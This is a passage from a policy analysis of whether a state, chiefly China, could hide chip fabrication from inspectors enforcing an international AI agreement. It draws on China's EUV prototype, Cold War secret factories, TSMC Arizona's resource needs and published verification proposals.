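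The sources described a crude but working machine, completed in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Shenzhen engineers had tried and failed to match the size of ASML's most advanced model, which is about as big as a school bus. Their machine was many times larger and nearly filled a factory floor. The hardest part was the optics, because the team could not obtain mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

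ASML's history is a reason for caution about those dates. The company had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines appeared only in 2019. The Chinese engineers have an advantage, since they know the method works and have colleagues who helped develop it. But the report doesn't give the power of their light source or how long it could run without a fault. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that real progress would mean a powerful, reliable and clean light source.

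### How the laboratory became known

The project stayed out of the press for several years. Reuters describes the machine as the result of a six-year government initiative, and the prototype had been running for most of a year when the story appeared. In April 2025, after the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. He may yet be right about commercial machines, and he may have known more than he said, but nothing in his remark suggests that ASML, the company with the most to lose, had heard of the prototype. Western intelligence agencies may have known about it earlier without telling anyone.

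People revealed the machine's existence, as émigrés had revealed the Leningrad bureau that helped to found Zelenograd. No satellite could have seen the machine inside its building. Its location is still partly hidden, since Reuters named the city but not the address. Its purpose became known at the same time as its existence, and there was no output to hide.

The project left traces before anyone talked. Recruiters from Huawei had been approaching ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. Government documents set out signing bonuses of three to five million yuan for chip specialists who returned to China, and an optics institute in Changchun that worked on the prototype advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. A team led by Lin Nan, who had once run ASML's light source work, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An analyst could have concluded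 from these traces that China was working hard on EUV, as expected, but not that a complete machine was already producing light.

The team also had to buy parts abroad, which export controls evidently slowed but did not stop. It salvaged some parts from older ASML machines and found others on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that concealed the final buyer. According to two of the sources, the prototype also contained restricted components from Nikon and Canon in Japan. Canon said it was unaware of this, and Nikon declined to comment.

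A prototype EUV machine that makes no chips would not have undermined an agreement based on counting chips, but it could matter later. As long as ASML is the only supplier, its sales records are a fairly complete list of the places that could be using EUV. If China secretly built a factory for EUV machines, that list would no longer be reliable. The project would also be much larger than one laboratory, and the aliases and separate compounds that kept a small team secret would have to hide several factories and their suppliers.

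### What has come out since

The Chinese government and companies have since disclosed more about the general effort, but nothing definite about the Shenzhen machine. In May 2026, a few days before President Trump visited Beijing, state television showed vice-premier Ding Xuexiang touring a Huawei chip laboratory that it had never featured before. The Next Web notes that the broadcast did not disclose what the laboratory was developing. The laboratory was in Shanghai, on a research campus of 104 buildings that Huawei expects to hold 35,000 researchers, so its existence could hardly have stayed secret anyway. The Soviet Union similarly publicised Zelenograd but kept quiet about the work done there.

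China has made the most progress with older technology. Its fabs still depend on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a longer wavelength and need several exposures to print the finest patterns. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that Chinese companies had begun to produce an advanced type of DUV machine.

In September the Financial Times reported, again citing unnamed people, that Huawei was financing the Chinese lithography suppliers and helping to get their machines into fabs. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the findings that Yuliangsheng had helped to develop the leading Chinese DUV machine, that SMIC was testing it and Huawei was trying it on its own production lines, and that it used Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says that it sells lithography optics only to ASML.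 If both the findings and Zeiss's statement are true, the lenses reached China by a route that Zeiss did not intend, and its sales records would not show an inspector who has them now.

Later that month Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines. 凤凰网's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026) ("Richard Yu: EUV machines are key to making advanced chips, and China is developing them") reports the remark from a summary that Huawei published. Yu acknowledged that China still relied on DUV. According to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) ("Huawei Confirms the Development of Chinese EUV Lithography"), there was still no timetable. Yu confirmed the aim on the record about nine months after the Reuters report, but he did not confirm the prototype.

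In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of it was made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) put the device three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) reports that experts in South Korea doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, thought the announcement might be meant to persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless.

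The people close to the Shenzhen project, who expected chips by 2030, were more optimistic than these outsiders. The two groups were partly predicting different things, since a prototype can print a few working chips long before a factory would want to buy it. The sources may also have exaggerated the success of a project they admired. Nobody outside the laboratory has published a test of the machine, so the disagreement can't be settled yet.

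Jo's experts also mention pressure on state-funded projects to show results and attract money, which works against secrecy. A start-up needs investors, a toolmaker needs customers, and a research institute needs patents and recruits. Third Front factories depended on orders from a ministry and needed none of these. To hide a chip industry today, the Chinese government would have to fund it in a way that removed the need to advertise, as it apparently did in Shenzhen.

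### The strategic hinterland

The comparison with the Third Front comes up most often in discussions of China's "strategic hinterland" (*zhanlüe fudi*). The phrase gained prominence in December 2023, when the Communist Party's annual economic conference called for better placement of major industries and building up a national strategic hinterland. The Central Committee's reform decision of July 2024 repeated the call and added backups for key industries. Like Mao's plan, the idea is for the interior to keep the country supplied if the coast could not.

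The 2024 decision puts integrated circuits first in a list of supply chains that China should bring under its own control, and mentions the hinterland and the backups a few sentences later in the same passage. One can reasonably infer that planners would like a backup for chips, but the decision doesn't specify which industries are to have one. It also doesn't order chip production to move inland, or name any province, factory or date. The passage is about making supply chains more secure, which could mean protection against sanctions as much as against bombs.

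The party publicly announced the strategic hinterland policy at the outset, which it had not done with the Third Front. The announcement settles only the first of the four questions, whether the programme exists. The decision is a policy statement and would not normally list individual plants, so the lack of locations and products in it is not evidence for or against secret backup sites.

The projects that reporters have uncovered are on or near the coast, whereas the Third Front put its factories inland. The three Guanlan plants, PXW and the EUV laboratory are in or around Shenzhen, Si'En is in Qingdao, and Huawei's research campus and Yuliangsheng are in Shanghai. All are within reach of the suppliers and engineers that the Guizhou factories lacked. China also has inland chip plants, some of them well known. One, Wuhan Xinxin, is named on the American list of December 2024. A new fab in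 Sichuan or Hubei would therefore not by itself be evidence of a hidden programme, and inspectors would have to look at what it made and how much.

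## What carries over to a modern chip factory

The best public description of a leading fab is NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is building a group of fabs in Phoenix. It applied for an American subsidy under a programme run by NIST, the US standards agency, and the government had to study the site's effect on its surroundings before paying. The assessment therefore lists the power, water, land and staff that three fabs would need. An inspector can compare those needs with what the plants of the 1970s used and judge which parts of the history still apply.

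### A 1970s line and a leading fab

In the late 1960s and early 1970s a fab cost about 4 million dollars, or 31 million in 2024 prices, according to an article on the industry forum SemiWiki. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) puts the cost of a leading fab at 10 to 20 billion dollars, roughly 300 to 650 times as much after inflation. China had more than 600 semiconductor factories in 1977 and could tolerate many of them making almost nothing. No government could build that many leading fabs, so the old programmes are a poor guide to how many hidden plants to expect. They are better evidence of how much a government is willing to spend. The Third Front took nearly 40 per cent of China's construction budget for 16 years, and a single leading fab would be a small part of China's spending today.

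Each Arizona fab would use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, a steady load of about 119 megawatts. The first would need 4.755 million gallons (18 million litres) of water a day. Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025) gives almost the same total but adds that 65 per cent of it is recycled, so the fab may take much less from the city's supply. The Guizhou factories are a poor guide to supplying a fab with power. Their builders chose valleys that had no electricity and brought it in, and the planners of Factory 4504 rejected one site because it was beside a large substation, which a leading-edge fab needs. The uranium plant at Jinkouhe, whose substation showed up early in satellite pictures, is a closer precedent.

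Quartz (2026) reports that machinery makes up 70 to 80 per cent of a fab's cost. One EUV machine costs 350 million dollars and travels in 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates, according to The Republic of Agora (2024), and it needs a lot of support from its maker after the sale. The Soviet purchases are a good guide to how a state might try to buy such machines, through false customers and third countries, but not to its chances of success with EUV, because Soviet buyers could choose among makers in several countries, while ASML has no commercial rival. Engineers and spare parts have to keep arriving for years to service a machine, which gives inspectors further chances to notice it, though this helps little if nobody checks. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese fabs keep restricted machines running.

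The historical record is a better guide on materials. Poor local supplies held back both the Soviet plants and the base in Guizhou, and a leading fab needs far purer acids, solvents and specialty gases than they did. In Arizona, two gas companies are building plants on the campus, and TSMC expects to import some of its chemicals. A remote fab would have even more trouble getting supplies, but a fab near one of China's industrial cities would avoid this problem because the country now has a large chip industry with its own suppliers.

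Staffing has changed least, because know-how still moves with people. In Arizona, TSMC is copying an existing fab in Tainan as closely as American building rules allow, and it has brought in staff from abroad. The Yongguang plant had much the same relationship with Beijing Tube Factory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC allocates $20 billion to Arizona expansion* lists labour shortages and visa problems for foreign employees among the project's difficulties. An analyst who follows an established fab may notice when several hundred of its engineers leave.

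According to the assessment, the three fabs would employ 3,250 workers, while NIST's later page on the subsidy lists more than 6,000 manufacturing jobs. Even the lower figure averages more than a thousand people per fab who could talk about it, compared with about 600 at Yuguang, one of the Guizhou plants, in its early years.

Even with experienced staff and a working model, the first Arizona fab took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in the last quarter of 2024. Yongguang took about four years. A state building a fab in secret would have less outside help, and it might also get stuck between samples and volume production, as Soviet plants did.

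### What 10,000 wafers a month would make

Suppose that a hidden site processes 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer is 30 centimetres across and has room for about 60 large AI chips, and half of the chips work. In a year the site makes

$$10{,}000 \times 12 \times 60 \times 0.5 = 3.6 \text{ million chips}.$$

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. The number will have grown since, but one undeclared site of this size could have added 18 per cent to that count in a year. The site would be small by TSMC's standards. TSMC planned for 20,000 wafers a month at its first Arizona fab when it announced the fab in 2020, according to Wikipedia's *TSMC Arizona*. If power use scales with wafer output, the hidden site would draw about 60 megawatts, or less if the Arizona fab's capacity has risen since the plan.

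Smaller sites and worse yields give these yearly totals:

| Wafers a month | 20% of chips work | 50% work | 80% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,440,000 | 3,600,000 | 5,760,000 |
| 2,000 | 288,000 | 720,000 | 1,152,000 |
| 500 | 72,000 | 180,000 | 288,000 |
| 100 | 14,400 | 36,000 | 57,600 |

At a 50 per cent yield, about nine wafers a day would produce 100,000 chips a year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, estimates that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024. A line would need to process about 13 wafers a day to match that. The lowest threshold among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require monitoring of any group of chips at least as powerful as 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If each of the hidden site's chips were as powerful as an H100, the chips from one wafer would exceed that threshold.

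A site that small would cost more per wafer, because a line needs at least one of every kind of machine however few wafers it processes. It would also use more power per wafer, because the equipment that keeps the air clean has to run all the time. The sites in the bottom rows of the table are therefore physically possible but would be a very expensive way to make chips.

Yield could change the answer more than size does. If 60 chips fit on a wafer, each covers a little over eight square centimetres, and a 50 per cent yield at that size allows only about one fatal defect per 12 square centimetres. With one per square centimetre, about one large AI chip in 5,000 would work, and the site with 10,000 wafers a month would make some 1,500 good chips a year. The real figure would be higher because designers can switch off faulty parts of a chip, as Angstrem did with its memory. Even so, a hidden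 plant with the defect rates of the 1970s would be nearly useless for AI.

The example also counts only the main piece of silicon. Some AI processors use two such pieces, which would halve the number of finished products. AI processors also need special memory and advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies make nearly all the memory and that TSMC dominates the packaging. A government that hid only the fab would still have to get the memory and packaging, and its purchases might be easier to notice than the fab.

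Using the chips would take far more power than making them. An H100 with its supporting equipment draws about one kilowatt, so 3.6 million similar chips would need 3.6 gigawatts, around 60 times the load of the site that made them. An inspector who missed the fab could still find its chips once they were running. Chips in storage use no power, though, and The Republic of Agora points out that 609 H100s fit in one small freight box.

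In the 1970s a tiny batch of chips could matter, because a customer such as the Chinese missile programme needed so few. Training an advanced AI system takes tens of thousands of large chips at once, so a hidden plant today would have to be both technically capable and fairly big. As far as anyone knows, neither the Third Front nor the Soviet Union ever achieved both in secret chip production.

### The case that a hidden fab would come to light

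Size is the biggest obstacle to hiding a fab. The Arizona campus covers 1,129 acres, and NIST says its construction will create more than 20,000 jobs in total. A reporter for AZ Big Media described a building with 11 cooling towers on its roof and a tank that holds 6 million gallons of water. A single hidden fab would be smaller than this campus, but it would need the same kinds of equipment.

American photo interpreters had no good image of Jinkouhe between 1968 and 1974. A lack of images could no longer hide six years of construction, because commercial satellites now photograph most of the world's land almost every day and radar satellites can take images through cloud. Once a place looks suspicious, an analyst can also go back through old images to work out when the builders cleared the ground.

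Leading fabs also depend on very few equipment suppliers, so an inspector can start from ASML's sales records and ask where each machine is. No such records existed for the Third Front, whose factories got much of their equipment from other Chinese factories.

Workers could also expose a hidden plant. Suppose that it has 1,000 employees and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63 per cent, in the first year and 95 per cent within three years. Phones should raise these odds, because they have cameras and record workers' movements.

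But the answer depends on each worker's chance of exposing the plant, which nobody has measured. If that chance is one in 100,000 a year, the plant has only a 1 per cent risk of exposure each year. The history gives reason to think that a determined state can keep the chance low. Tens of thousands of people lived in Soviet nuclear towns that were on no map, and neighbours of Base 083 knew about its factories without the news necessarily reaching a foreign government. The Shenzhen laboratory that built the EUV prototype limited phone use by its more sensitive teams. Workers are a serious risk to a hidden fab, but an agreement should not assume that one of them will speak up in time.

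### The case that it could stay hidden

A suspicious building is easier to explain away in a country with many fabs. A new industrial building with a large power supply would not stand out in Shenzhen or Wuhan the way a new complex in a Guizhou valley did in 1966. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) counts about fifty industrial sites in the United States that draw enough power to mask a hidden load of 30 megawatts. They include refineries, steel mills and semiconductor fabs, and about half of them generate their own electricity, which an ordinary meter does not record. The study is about hidden data centres, but a small fab would be just as hard to pick out by its load.

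An inspector may learn little from the outside of a building, as Tomlinson thought of titanium plants in 1967. Cooling equipment is the best modern clue to a data centre, but it is less useful for identifying fabs. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a large array of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. Fabs are large, and 43 per cent of American commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a fab would not attract attention. Satellite pictures would show that a large factory had been built, and probably when, but they would be less useful for telling a leading fab from an older one or from a plant that makes display screens.

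The known fabs may offer the most room for concealment. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings that American regulators treat as separate, although an overhead track carries wafers between them and they in effect operate as one fab. An inspector allowed into only one building could not have accounted for what it made. Output can also leave a declared fab under a false name. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the best-documented chipmaker in the world. Under the worked example's assumptions, a hidden fab would have to process more than 5,500 wafers a month for a year to make as many.

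Domestic toolmaking would weaken the inspectors' strongest source, because a country that makes its own lithography machines has no import records for them and no foreign engineers servicing them. China already has its own advanced DUV machines and an EUV prototype. Deloitte considers China's method of printing fine patterns with DUV effective, but much slower and more expensive than EUV. A hidden fab that relied on it would need more machines and more exposures per wafer, and would probably have a lower yield. For the next few years, it is hard to imagine a secret EUV fab whose machines don't appear in ASML's records. A secret DUV fab making somewhat older AI chips is easier to imagine, and import records will become less useful for finding one as Chinese toolmakers improve.

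### Proposals for finding undeclared fabs

Research on verifying an AI agreement focuses more on data centres than on fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten categorised the measures in eight proposals. Six of the proposals would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on fab equipment. The measures for finding hidden sites are aimed at places that use chips.

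They justify this emphasis by arguing that nobody can build a covert fab for the most advanced AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex. They expect a covert fab to become feasible at some point, as better software lets developers build a dangerous system with fewer or weaker chips. But they think hidden data centres will already be the bigger problem by then, because data centres are smaller than fabs. Even now, they do not rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

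The argument is reasonable for a world in which ASML and TSMC remain indispensable, but it relies on size more than the history justifies. The Third Front built hundreds of large plants whose products American interpreters could not identify. Secret chip production fell short because of poor yields, missing materials and a shortage of skilled people. These obstacles shrink when a country has a good open chip industry, and China's is much better than it was. The ranking of risks may also be incomplete, because a hidden fab keeps adding chips while a hidden data centre holds a fixed number. For this reason, a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, which last only a few years.

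Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and suggest that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They would have intelligence agencies combine satellite images with human sources to find unregistered plants. They would also look for unusual spending, follow the movements of key specialists, and track machines and materials, although they are unsure whether the raw materials for AI chips are distinctive enough to be worth tracking. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar methods and adds that satellites and electricity records could confirm that a fab had shut down.

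*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes three ways a state could hide chip production: under-reporting the output of declared machines, putting undeclared machines in a declared fab, and building an undeclared fab. To find undeclared machines in a declared fab, inspectors would compare the building with its design, check what the fab buys and monitor everything that goes in and out. To find an undeclared fab, they would have to rely on intelligence and suppliers' sales records. Only this last task resembles the work of the American photo interpreters. The other two require site access, which the interpreters never had but a treaty could provide.

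Even with access to a fab, inspectors need several methods. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection when chips come from a known fab. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya suggests that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its production records now, so that any later alteration could be detected. That would help account for chips made by TSMC, but not for those made elsewhere.

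People are central to most of the plans. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification, three of which are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement. They admit that nobody knows how well whistleblower programmes would work, because this depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The paper is about hidden computing, but its priorities also fit the history of chip plants. Photographs revealed the factories of the Third Front, but learning what a factory made usually took a person, a product or a document.

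Random inspections, which work well against a scattered network, would do much less against one fab. The study of power monitoring imagines 130 small groups of chips hidden among 235,000 possible sites, and finds that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would very probably uncover at least one. If there are $k$ hidden sites and inspectors visit a random fraction $f$ of the candidates, the chance of finding at least one is about

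$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

If 130 sites are hidden, inspectors who visit 2.3 per cent of the candidates at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one fab is hidden, they would have to visit 95 per cent of the candidates for the same chance. Visiting that many is practical only if other evidence has already cut the list to a few dozen places. The United States has about fifty large power users, which would be a short enough list, but the number for China could be very different.

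The writers mostly draw their historical lessons from nuclear weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) bases its search for covert projects on past searches for secret weapons programmes, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the more than 23,000 seals that international inspectors keep on nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite neither the Third Front nor the Soviet chip industry. The nuclear cases are better evidence about inspections, because inspectors were there. But the chip cases tell us more about yield, since a fab's size and power use, unlike a uranium plant's, don't give some idea of its output.

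### The plants that nobody found

All of this reasoning, like the declassified American files, rests on programmes that came to light, which makes detection look more reliable than it is. The nuclear record has the same weakness. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* reports that the strongest verification systems have had "zero known major failures" and caught each of the few known serious violations, but an undetected violation would not appear in either count.

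The gap is probably small for the old chip industries. After China opened its economy and the Soviet Union collapsed, plants that had depended on military orders had to advertise, merge or go bankrupt, and veterans wrote histories. A secret factory that made chips in large numbers would have left behind customers, equipment and former employees, and it is unlikely that all of them would have stayed hidden for decades. A small institute with one military customer could have stayed hidden more easily. Wang Shouwu's low national total for 1977 also makes it unlikely that historians have missed a highly productive Chinese plant.

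Today's programmes have had no such opening, and of those that reporters have uncovered, only the EUV laboratory was seriously hidden. Averaging the cases that have ended would not show how long secrets usually last, because the average leaves out the most successful projects, which are still secret.

Deciding how much of this doubt to accept is partly a political choice. War on the Rocks describes the talks before the 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty, in which the two sides could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Neither side's number came from its seismologists. The governments eventually left underground tests out of the treaty.

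Researchers could reduce the doubt by testing detection on plants whose identity they already know. A 2025 test did this for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a computer program using satellite images recognised every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all of those below. No one appears to have published an equivalent test for fabs. Such a test would ask analysts to sort unlabelled pictures of known fabs, display factories, chemical works and warehouses. Repeating it with power records or purchasing data would show how much each kind of evidence improves the result. The test would not cover deliberately disguised plants, but its error rate would not depend on which secret programmes happened to be exposed.
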